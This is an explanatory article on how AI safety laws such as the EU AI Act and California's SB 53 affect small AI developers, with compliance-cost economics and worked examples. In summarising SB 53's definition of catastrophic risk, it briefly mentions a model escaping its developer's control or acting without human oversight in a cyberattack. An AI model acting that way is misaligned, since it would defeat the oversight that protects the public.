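# AI safety regulation and its cost to small developers

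## Who small AI developers are and which rules reach them

AI safety regulation is the body of laws and published standards that aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Some rules concern ordinary decisions, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, and others concern disasters, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. All of them have compliance costs, such as staff time, legal advice, audits, delays and dropped features. A large company may hardly notice these costs, but they can determine whether a small developer releases its product at all. A small developer here means a person, volunteer project, non-profit or young company that builds or adapts AI with few staff and little revenue.

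The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which bases its requirements on the product and not the company. As TechRound's *Experts Comment* points out, a three-person startup that builds a CV-screening tool faces the same requirements as a firm of 10,000 that builds an identical one. Critics of the Act call this a structural flaw, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects loses the same job whatever the company's size. This argument is harder to dismiss for graver harms, such as a model helping a terrorist, because the developer's small size does not reduce the harm to the victims.

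In the opening findings of SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, California's legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also acknowledges that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

Small companies tend to complain more about the number of rules than about any single one. At a roundtable that Axios (2026) held in New York in June, Josh Schwartz, who runs the startup Phaselaw, said it was "nearly impossible" for an organization to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. A group that speaks for startups sponsored the event, so complaints were to be expected. Schwartz was also talking about privacy law, and a fair part of what founders call AI regulation is older law. Not all founders agree with the complaint.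 The founder of LaunchLemonade, a small AI firm, argued in Observer that startups which build in compliance early can enter regulated markets while their competitors are still reworking their products, though the same article warns that small firms may retreat from AI if the rules look too complex.

A good deal of this quarrel shrinks once one asks which developer, and which law. Both questions need some vocabulary.

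### Models, systems and compute

An AI model is the trained core of a product. It is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. A system is the whole product that people use. The US government's glossary in NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* treats a model as a component. In the CV-screening tool, the model reads a CV and returns a score. The system also includes the upload page, the database, and a rule, possibly more harmful than the model, that hides every applicant below a certain score.

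A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer uses it. The startup that sells the screening tool is a developer, and the employer that runs it on applicants is a deployer. EU law calls the developer a "provider". Small companies are often both developer and deployer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to set a model's weights during training. The largest training runs now need more than 10^26. Lawmakers like this measure because it gives them an idea of a model's capability before anyone has tested it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls it a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests. In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations and gave figures above 10^26 for only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Many of these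 figures are outsiders' estimates. Where companies disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Few small developers train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on their own data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's. They estimate that the final training run probably cost under $1,000, and that all the research behind the two companies' models cost roughly $1 billion.

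To fine-tune a model on their own machines, developers need access to its weights. A model whose weights have been published is called open-weight. Anyone can download, run and modify it, and its developer cannot recall it. "Open source" is a stricter term, which under the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. Openness by that standard is declining. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

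### Five kinds of small developer

Some small AI developers are volunteers who maintain open software. The program llama.cpp, for example, began as the work of one programmer, Georgi Gerganov. Meta's first LLaMA model needed Nvidia hardware, but Willison recounts on his weblog that llama.cpp let him run a version of it on his laptop. Such software contains no model and trains none, but a great many people use it to run models. Other volunteers publish models. An account called Bingsu offers "adetailer", a set of small models that image-making programs use to find and retouch faces and hands. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and credit that account with 5.3% of all downloads since 2020, compared with 4.6% for Facebook.

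Models from unaffiliated individuals accounted for 38.7% of downloads of popular open models in 2025, compared with 37.0% for companies, 9.6% for volunteer communities, 9.2% for universities and 5.4% for non-profits. Volunteers are therefore a significant part of open-model development, although downloads are only a rough measure of use. These figures exclude closed models, whose weights stay with the company. Longpre and colleagues also cite research in which closed models took 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

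Non-profit and university labs usually build for research, and share more than their weights. EleutherAI, which started as a grassroots collective, produced the Pythia family of language models together with software that other labs use to train and test theirs. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers from 14 open projects and describe the range of such efforts. At the far end is BigScience, in which more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations built a model called BLOOM on a supercomputer that the French government subsidized. A legal duty needs a person or organization to carry it out, and with a thousand contributors it is not obvious who that would be. (For BLOOM, Hugging Face coordinated the work.)

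Some startups build on another company's model. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of Nous Research, which offers fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama. Many others never work with the weights and instead pay to send requests to a model that OpenAI or Anthropic runs. These startups did not choose the model's training data and often cannot find out what it was, which matters when a law requires them to document how their product works. Engine, an association that lobbies for startups, argues in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* that rules for the makers of the big models therefore matter to startups too. That is plausible, since a supplier can pass on costs or restrict access, but these indirect effects are much harder to see than a legal bill.

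A startup that trains a specialized model controls the whole process but needs far less compute than the largest developers, and compute is a poor guide to quality when the task is narrow. Recraft V3, an image model from the startup Recraft, ranked near the top of image-generation leaderboards in mid-2025, although Epoch AI judged from the company's resources that its training had probably used fewer than 10^25 operations. Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 image model, reportedly took less than 10^23 operations, which is a thousandth of the figure in the American laws.

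Young companies trying to reach the frontier are the hardest to classify. Arcee AI, founded in San Francisco in 2023, at first adapted other people's models. In late 2025 it bet much of its remaining cash on training its own model, Trinity Large, which has open weights and 400 billion parameters. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's whole 2025 line-up cost about $20 million, including salaries. Arcee then had about 30 employees, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*, and Trinity Large trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on many tests.

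Arcee's model was almost certainly not a frontier model in the legal sense. Mint reports that training used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, or about 5.8 billion chip-seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That gives a maximum of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a seventh of the American threshold, and real runs fall well short of the maximum. But while Arcee is still tiny by headcount, it is no longer small by funding. In September 2026 investors valued it at more than $1 billion and put in what one source told *Fortune* was at least $150 million, and the company plans larger models.

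### Catastrophic and societal risk

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

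The statutory definition applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover the same 51 deaths if the model that contributed to them fell below the compute threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that this limit rests on an uncertain judgment about where such dangers come from.

Societal risk covers harms spread across many people, often with a small effect on each, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Goodwin (2025), a law firm's note on SB 53, distinguishes these harms from the risks the law covers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by IISD, also puts effects on the labor market and human autonomy in a separate category, which it calls "systemic risks". This term is confusing because the EU's AI Act uses it for the dangers of the most powerful models, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than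 10^25 operations.

The distinction matters in the dispute about small developers because a developer's size affects the two kinds of harm differently. The total harm from a biased hiring tool grows with the number of applicants it processes, so a startup with forty customers will usually do less harm than a market leader, even if each wronged applicant suffers just as much. But one user with the right model may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer's sales are a very poor guide to how severe it would be.

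### Two families of law, and standards besides

Use-based laws set duties according to an AI system's purpose. They include most of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The AI Act sorts systems into tiers by potential harm, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and education among the sensitive uses. Use-based laws mostly address societal risk and can apply to firms of any size.

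Frontier-safety laws regulate the developers of the most powerful general models, whatever people use them for, and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 was the first in the United States, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The California and New York laws apply to developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers below that threshold have no mandatory obligations under the California act, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. Buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business subject to New York's law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the state exempts some academic research. Several bills in Congress would create national duties, but none had become law by late November 2026. Tam, a lawyer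 at Baker McKenzie, describes the federal approach so far as mostly voluntary.

The EU's AI Act spans more than one family of rules, because a separate part of it covers general-purpose models. Open-source developers get some exemptions in that part and elsewhere in the Act, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that these are partial and do not apply to models with systemic risk.

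Voluntary standards are a third source of duties. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. No law requires it, but a bank choosing a supplier can insist on it, which makes it about as binding as a law for a startup that needs the bank's business. Investors can have a similar effect. The founder of LaunchLemonade writes that investors now judge AI products on regulatory readiness as well as growth.

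The table shows which of these rules normally apply to whom. A "listed use" is one that a use-based law names, such as hiring or lending.

| Developer | Use-based laws | US frontier-safety laws | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainer of open software | Seldom; the EU exempts much open-source work | No | By choice |
| Non-profit or university lab | Only if it offers a system for a listed use; EU model rules may apply in part | Not below 10^26 operations | By choice, or if a partner insists |
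| Startup building on another company's model | Yes, for a listed use | Not directly, though its supplier may fall under them | Often, through customers |
| Startup training a specialized model | Yes, for a listed use | No; too little compute, and often too narrow a model | Often, through customers |
| Young company trying to reach the frontier | Yes, for a listed use; EU model rules also apply | Once a training run exceeds 10^26 operations | Often, through customers and investors |

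Developers can move from one category to another. Arcee went from adapting other companies' models to training a very large one of its own in about two years, and a volunteer who turns a hobby project into a paid hiring tool becomes subject to laws on how AI is used, even without training a new model. The legal definitions can also change. SB 53 directs a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend whether the legislature should change them.

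## Why the same rule costs a small developer more

The work that a use-based law creates depends mostly on the product and very little on how many customers buy it, so its cost is largely fixed. A small company has fewer sales to cover that cost, which explains most of the complaint that regulation is harder on small companies. But in the most detailed American data, firms with about 500 employees spend the largest share of their payroll on compliance, and the smallest firms spend the smallest share.

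### What a developer pays for

A developer first has to find out which rules apply. Even an exempt firm has to spend money to learn that it is exempt, and it may want a lawyer to confirm it. If a rule does apply, the developer has to set up a procedure for assessing risks, a set of tests, and a system for keeping records, and put somebody in charge of them. In principle this happens once per product, but a startup that replaces the model inside its product may have to redo much of the work.

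Compliance also involves recurring work, such as monitoring the product and keeping its documents up to date. Some of this work grows with sales. For example, if rejected applicants can ask for an explanation, a tool that screens more applicants will produce more requests.

Some rules also require an outside audit. AI audits are too new to have much of a record, but financial audits offer a comparison. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, larger public companies must pay an auditor to check their internal financial controls. Smaller ones are exempt until they outgrow the exemption. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, followed 98 companies that lost the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, since some companies pay their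 auditor to help them prepare, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. The sample does not represent all public companies, and the fees cover the whole audit because auditors seldom bill for the extra check separately.

GAO also notes that a small company's auditor may have to do more testing, because large companies tend to have better control systems, which save the auditor work. Companies have internal costs on top of audit fees. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

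Firms may recover part of their compliance spending through cheaper capital. Research that GAO reviewed found that young companies with lighter disclosure duties sold their shares at a steeper discount when they went public, presumably because investors knew less about them. Counting only what firms spend on compliance will therefore overstate its net cost.

### Dividing a fixed cost by sales

Let F be the fixed cost of compliance in a year, q the number of units sold, and v the compliance cost that each extra sale brings. Then:

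compliance cost per unit sold = F/q + v

Doubling sales halves the fixed cost per unit sold but doesn't change the variable cost per unit. A firm with revenue R spends a share F/R of it on the fixed cost F.

The following example is invented. Two companies sell the same hiring tool for $50,000 a year per customer. One has ten staff and the other a thousand, and both earn $300,000 per employee. The law costs each of them a fixed $150,000 a year, plus $500 per customer for handling applicants' requests.

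| | Ten-person firm | Thousand-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers (q) | 60 | 6,000 |
| Revenue (R) | $3 million | $300 million |
| Fixed compliance cost (F) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total compliance cost (F + vq) | $180,000 | $3.15 million |
| Compliance cost per customer (F/q + v) | $3,000 | $525 |
| Fixed cost as a share of revenue (F/R) | 5% | 0.05% |

The large firm pays more than 17 times as much in total but less than a fifth as much per customer, so either firm could cite an accurate figure to claim the heavier burden. The cost per customer puts the small firm at a disadvantage because the two compete on price, and the small firm has to recover $3,000 from each customer while the large one has to recover $525.

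Compliance costs rise with company size, because larger companies are more complicated, but they rise much more slowly than revenue. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million internally on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance. Companies with revenue above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

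Smaller public companies also paid more for outside audits relative to their revenue in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites GAO figures from the time showing that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. That is almost a ninefold difference, although companies would have paid some of those fees without the law.

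### Delay and uncertainty

A startup that has to finish its compliance work before it can launch must keep paying its staff during the delay. The simplest estimate of what the delay costs is S × m, where S is monthly spending and m is the number of months lost. This exceeds the direct cost F when m is greater than F/S.

If each employee of the invented ten-person firm costs $15,000 a month, overheads included, the firm spends $150,000 a month before its first sale. F, the fixed cost of compliance in the first year, is also $150,000, so any delay longer than a month costs more than F. A three-month delay costs $450,000, which is more than a third of the firm's money if it has $1.2 million in the bank.

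If the thousand-person firm also had ten people on this product, the delay would cost it the same $150,000 a month, but its other 990 employees would still be earning revenue. The estimate is too high if staff can do other useful work while they wait. It is too low because it omits lost sales and customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime. Still, for a firm with one product and little cash, whether it must comply before launch or can do so afterwards may matter more than the cost of the paperwork.

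Uncertainty also costs firms money indirectly. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that regulators will interpret a new law in a way that forces a $1.5 million redesign. The expected cost is $150,000 for either firm. The thousand-person firm can pay for the redesign if necessary, but the ten-person firm probably cannot, so it may drop the feature now and take that loss even if regulators never adopt the interpretation.

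There is some evidence that this sort of risk matters a good deal. Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang measured regulation by analyzing what public companies said on their earnings calls. They found that larger companies had the advantage, and attributed their results more to the risk of compliance problems than to the direct expense.

Small firms do not, however, complain of uncertainty or regulation more often than large ones. The European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (2025), which covers some 13,000 firms, found that 82% of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) called uncertainty about the future an obstacle to investment, compared with 84% of large firms. For business regulation, the figures were 68% and 70%. These shares combine minor obstacles with major ones, and uncertainty about the future covers tariffs and wars as well as laws.

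### Firms that never start

A fixed cost also sets a minimum size below which a business cannot survive. Let G be the firm's other fixed costs, mostly salaries, and let k be what a customer pays minus what it costs to serve that customer, before compliance. The firm breaks even when its sales reach:

minimum viable sales = (G + F) / (k − v)

In the invented example, G is $1.8 million a year for the ten-person firm. If serving a customer costs $9,500, then k is $40,500. The firm needs 45 customers to break even without the law and 49 with it. This increase of about 9% would hurt the firm but is unlikely to put it out of business.

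For a two-person firm selling the same tool, G is only $360,000, and its minimum rises by more than 40%, from 9 customers to 13. The percentage increase depends on how large F is relative to the firm's other fixed costs, so it is greatest for the smallest and most frugal firms. Volunteers who give their software away earn nothing from an additional user, so no number of users will cover F. They need an exemption, a sponsor or a way to comply at no cost.

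Two founders who expect to find 11 customers might start a company if the law did not exist, but decide against it under the law. A survey of compliance costs would miss them because they have no company to survey. It would cover only firms that could afford the rule, or expected to, so it would understate the cost to small businesses. This argument is sound, but nobody can count the companies that were never started, so an advocate can suggest almost any number.

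In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Singla (2023) used machine learning to extract compliance costs from American regulatory documents from 1970 to 2018. When those costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. Singla also studied how strongly new firms respond to profit opportunities, as measured by Tobin's Q, the ratio of companies' market value to the cost of replacing their assets. The response was weaker where regulation had made an industry more concentrated, as one would expect if fixed costs were keeping founders out.

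Besides deterring new firms, a fixed cost drives out the least profitable existing ones, and the survivors pick up their customers. Macedoni and Weinberger, writing in ProMarket, give the example of a $500,000 compliance bill, which can bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but is negligible for one with $200 billion. They find that American industries where regulation increased also had more business closures, and that small firms account for all of this relationship. They add that the pattern does not prove that regulation caused the closures.

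### Why mid-sized firms may pay most

If fixed costs alone determined the burden, it would fall steadily as firms grew. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tested this on data for the whole American economy and found that the burden does not fall steadily.

They started from a government database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks, 19,636 in total. They searched for words such as "regulation" and removed false matches by hand, such as "codes" when it meant computer code. This left 829 tasks related to regulation, and they scored each between 0 and 1 for how closely it was related. From these scores they estimated the share of time each occupation spends on compliance, which was 34.3% for compliance officers and zero for many others. They then applied these estimates to 2002 to 2014 data from a federal survey of jobs and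 wages, which covers about 1.2 million workplaces over each three-year cycle. This let them calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory work.

The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill this way, or 3.33% on a broader definition that includes tax. Across the economy, this came to between $79 billion and $239 billion in 2014. The measure seems to respond to changes in the law. It rose for credit-card issuers after Congress restricted their fees in 2009, while it stayed flat for other lenders. It fell for oil and gas producers after Congress exempted them from some environmental rules in 2005.

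The share of the wage bill that goes to compliance is about 1.1% for firms with one or two employees, rises to about 1.67% at around 500 employees, and then declines. On average, mid-sized firms devote a 47% larger share to compliance than the smallest firms and an 18% larger share than the largest. The abstract of Trebbi and Zhang's article in the *Review of Financial Studies* gives the same 47% and 18% figures. According to ECGI, a corporate-governance research institute, the journal published the article in April 2026.

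Trebbi and colleagues explain the curve by two opposing forces. Many American rules exempt small firms or set lighter requirements for them, and a growing company loses these exemptions one by one, which raises the share. Economies of scale lower it, because a large company can hire specialists who do the work more efficiently. Between 50 and 5,000 employees, the part of compliance work that specialists do almost triples. A firm of 500 is in the worst position because it has outgrown most of the exemptions but is still too small to spread the cost well.

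Small firms might also spend less because inspectors ignore them. Trebbi and colleagues tested this by separating tasks where spending changes when the rules change from those where it changes when agencies hire more enforcement staff. The first group accounts for 0.55 of the 0.57 percentage point gap between the smallest and the mid-sized firms, so lax enforcement explains very little of it.

This is strong evidence that regulation in general does not weigh most on the smallest firms, but it is weaker evidence about startups. The measure counts existing employees' wages and, in one version, equipment. It leaves out outside lawyers and lost opportunities, and does not separately capture the one-off costs of learning the rules and setting up systems, which are much of what a new company pays to comply. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers make up only 2.8% of compliance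 costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but those are industry-wide averages, and a ten-person company is unlikely to have a lawyer on staff.

The method also assigns everyone in an occupation the same amount of regulatory work, so a founder who spends her weekends on documentation is counted as doing no more of it than the average chief executive. Trebbi and colleagues looked for differences within occupations in 14 million job advertisements, and found that mid-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small ones for the same occupation. But the advertisements miss the work founders do themselves, since founders do not advertise their own jobs.

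Firms with workplaces in several states spend more on compliance than firms of the same size in a single state. A startup that sells online can have customers in every state while it still has only one office, so it may face some of the legal complexity of a national company very early.

Later studies of particular industries and regions fit better with the simple view that compliance costs smaller firms proportionally more. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used ten years of surveys, each covering 370 to 606 American community banks. Depending on the year, the smallest quarter of the banks attributed 11% to 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, and the largest quarter 5.6% to 9.6%. The gap was statistically significant in every year. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Pruning the Rulebook* also finds that compliance costs in Canadian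 finance fall disproportionately on smaller firms.

Most of the banks that Siems studied probably have fewer than 500 employees. If so, he finds that the burden falls as banks get larger, over the same range of sizes where Trebbi and colleagues find that it rises. The data may explain some of the disagreement, since bankers estimated their own costs and have a reason to estimate high. A more likely explanation, though hard to prove, is that even a tiny bank has to follow a great deal of banking law, while many of the rules for larger employers don't apply to a tiny shop or workshop.

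The widest gap appears in the European Investment Bank's survey, where wages for compliance staff came to 1.8% of turnover at SMEs and 0.4% at large firms, and 22% of SMEs devoted more than a tenth of their staff to compliance. Two features of the measure exaggerate the difference. In a company of eight, one person who handles the paperwork is 12.5% of the staff. The bank's economists also divide by turnover, whereas Trebbi and colleagues divide by wages, so a small firm that spends a larger share of its revenue on wages will look more burdened even if its employees spend the same share of their time on compliance.

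Singla's estimates, as quoted in CEI's *Champagne Regulations on a Beer Budget*, fall in between, at $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones. CEI campaigns for less regulation, but even the figures it quotes differ by a factor of only 1.7, far less than the hundredfold difference in F/R in the invented example. Real small firms are exempt from many rules, and much of real compliance cost grows with the business. A startup with a hiring tool may be closer to the small bank than to the small shop, because use-based laws can apply to it from its first customer.

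## What laws on AI uses require of small firms

The EU's AI Act sets out in detail what a use-based law can require of a firm with only one customer. If the ten-person firm from the invented example sells its CV-screening tool in Europe, then from December 2, 2027 it will have to carry out the duties below, most of them before it may sell the tool.

### From classification to the first sale

The firm first works out its tool's risk class. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A tool that does only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a common format, can be exempt from the high-risk class, but not if it profiles people, which includes scoring applicants. A firm with an exempt tool must still write down its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to abolish this registration,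 but according to the law firm Cooley, the EU's legislators kept it in a simplified form. The firm only has to classify the tool once unless the tool's purpose changes.

This test does not depend on a firm's headcount or revenue. The Act's method comes from EU product-safety law, under which a small toymaker has to meet the same limits on toxic paint as a large one. Headcount is also a poor guide to how many people a tool affects. If each of the firm's 60 customers receives 5,000 applications a year, software made by ten people scores 300,000 applications a year. If the Act exempted small developers, a large employer could get an untested tool by buying from one.

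The firm then needs a risk-management system, which is essentially a written record of what could go wrong and what the firm has done about it. For example, a hiring tool might mark down career breaks and so reject more mothers. The record also has to cover foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everybody below a certain score without looking at their applications. The firm sets up the system once but has to review it regularly for as long as the tool is on the market.

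Data governance is probably the hardest duty for a small firm. The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the firm must look for biases and correct them. To check whether the tool disfavors applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the firm needs to know some applicants' ethnic origin, which EU privacy law normally forbids it to process. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, sets the conditions for an exception. The firm may use such data only if no alternative, including synthetic data, would work. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias and may not share them with other parties, which could make it awkward to hire an outside specialist, as a firm of ten naturally would. Much of the work recurs whenever the firm retrains its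 model.

A startup that rents another company's model needs the supplier's help with much of this. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the startup needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Under a related rule, a firm that turns somebody else's general AI system into a hiring tool takes over the legal duties for it, and the original provider has to help with documents and testing. But the provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which a large supplier can do in its terms of use at no cost.

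The firm then writes its technical documentation, which describes how the tool works, what data it was trained on, how the firm tested it and how accurate it was. The firm has to finish this documentation before the first sale, update it as the product changes and keep it for ten years. It must also write instructions for the employers who will use the tool.

Logging and human oversight are mostly engineering work. The tool has to record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct how it was working, and the firm has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For oversight, recruiters must be able to understand and overrule a score, and the design should help them notice when they are trusting the scores too much. The firm builds these features once, although storing logs costs more as sales grow.

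A quality-management system sets out a firm's procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incidents, and names who is responsible for what. Many manufacturers already have one, but a ten-person software company would probably have to write these procedures and then keep following them.

A firm that makes a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment. It checks its work against the EU's AI Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Among the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require an outside assessor. The firm therefore avoids audit fees like those that companies pay under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying model might count as one, unless the firm planned for the change and covered it in the first assessment.

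Registration means entering the tool in the same EU database and keeping the entry current. After that the firm can sell.

The firm then has to monitor the tool's performance for as long as customers use it, following a written plan. It also has to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. For a hiring tool, a serious incident would most likely be a breach of anti-discrimination law. A small developer will have trouble finding out about one, because it usually doesn't know whom employers hired. The Commission has to publish a template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties start.

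Most of this list is fixed cost, and the firm has to pay for most of it before the tool has earned anything.

### Relief for small firms

The Act offers relief to SMEs, which in EU law are firms with fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. An SME may present its technical documentation on a simplified form, though the form must cover the same elements as the full version. The Commission has to design the form, and outside assessors have to accept it.

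SMEs may also meet some of the quality-management requirements in a simplified way. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises could do this. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees, so the invented firm, with ten, would not have qualified. Firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises cannot use this option, which broadly excludes any firm in which another company owns a quarter or more of the shares. Shares held by venture capital funds mostly don't count, which helps startups.

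Outside assessors must charge small firms lower fees, in proportion to their size. This does not help the maker of a CV-screening tool, which has no assessor to pay.

SMEs get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where a firm develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before launching it. Access is normally free for them, and authorities may not fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. But the Omnibus gave member states until August 2, 2027 to have a sandbox running. If a country takes until then, a firm would have four months in the sandbox before the high-risk duties begin.

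The lower cap on fines is worth more. For most breaches, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. With revenue of $3 million, the invented firm could be fined at most $90,000. Under the rule for large companies, its maximum would be €15 million, more than five years' revenue. Authorities must also consider a small firm's economic viability when they set a fine. Both provisions reduce how much a small firm could lose by making a mistake, and so reduce the financial risk of being unsure what the Act requires.

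None of the relief lowers the standard the tool has to meet. The amended Act lets small firms scale their quality management to their size, but they must still "respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. The firm saves on forms and procedures but still has to find representative data, test for bias and build the logging, which is probably most of the work for a product of this kind.

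### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027. The same delay applies to the other uses listed in the annex, such as credit and education. For AI that works as a safety component in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favor, with 174 abstentions.

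The Omnibus also extended much of the SME relief to small mid-caps. These are companies that have outgrown the SME class but have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They may now use the simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size, and they get priority in a new EU-level sandbox. They also get the lower cap on most fines, but not on those for practices the Act bans. The simplified quality-management option remains limited to SMEs.

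Legislators extended the relief beyond SMEs because a growing company suddenly faces the rules for large enterprises when it leaves the SME class. The extension fits well with the finding by Trebbi and colleagues that American firms of about 500 employees bear the heaviest burden, since a European firm of that size can now qualify for relief. A ten-person startup gains nothing from the extension and loses a small advantage over its bigger competitors.

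Other changes affect firms of every size. The Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. It covers general image tools if users can readily produce such material with them and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the tool, and the legislators specifically mention open-source releases. For a volunteer who publishes image software, the ban may matter more than anything else in the Omnibus.

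### The case for the delay, and the objection

The argument for delay is mainly about standards. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows them is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. This presumption may help a small firm more than any of the SME relief, because the standards turn a phrase like "sufficiently representative" into something an engineer can check. The standards were not ready in time for August 2026, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. The European Parliament and Council concluded that these delays had made the burden "heavier than expected" and that keeping the date risked increasing costs significantly.

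Without standards, each firm would have had to decide for itself what the Act requires and hope that the regulator agreed, and small firms are the least able to handle that uncertainty. The reasoning is sound, but the new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready, so the problem will return if the standards are late again. The delay also put startups that had prepared early at a disadvantage. It came six days before the original deadline, when they had already paid for much of the work, and it gave competitors that had done nothing another 16 months.

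The objection to the delay is that job applicants will face another 16 months of hiring tools that nobody had to test for bias under the Act. Anti-discrimination and privacy law still protect them, as does the Act's ban on most systems that infer emotions at work. An applicant who suspects discrimination can sue, but she will need evidence, and the Omnibus postponed the documentation and logging requirements that might have produced it.

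The exemption for older tools is harder to defend. A tool already on the market when the duties start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. If the developer sells even one copy before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. A CV-screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. The original Act had the same rule, but the Omnibus delayed the deadline by 16 months, which lets more products qualify.

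The exemption gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even where a change would make the tool fairer. It also disadvantages a startup that enters the market in 2028, which has to bear costs that older competitors avoid. The exemption matters less if hiring software changes often. AI products change a lot, so many tools will probably lose it within a few years, but it is unclear how large a change must be to count as significant.

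Postponing the duties was probably right from a small firm's point of view, but legislators did not need to leave the exemption for older tools open-ended to do so. The Act sets a final date of August 2, 2030 for tools meant for public authorities, and legislators could have set one for private employers' tools as well.

### Colorado's two laws

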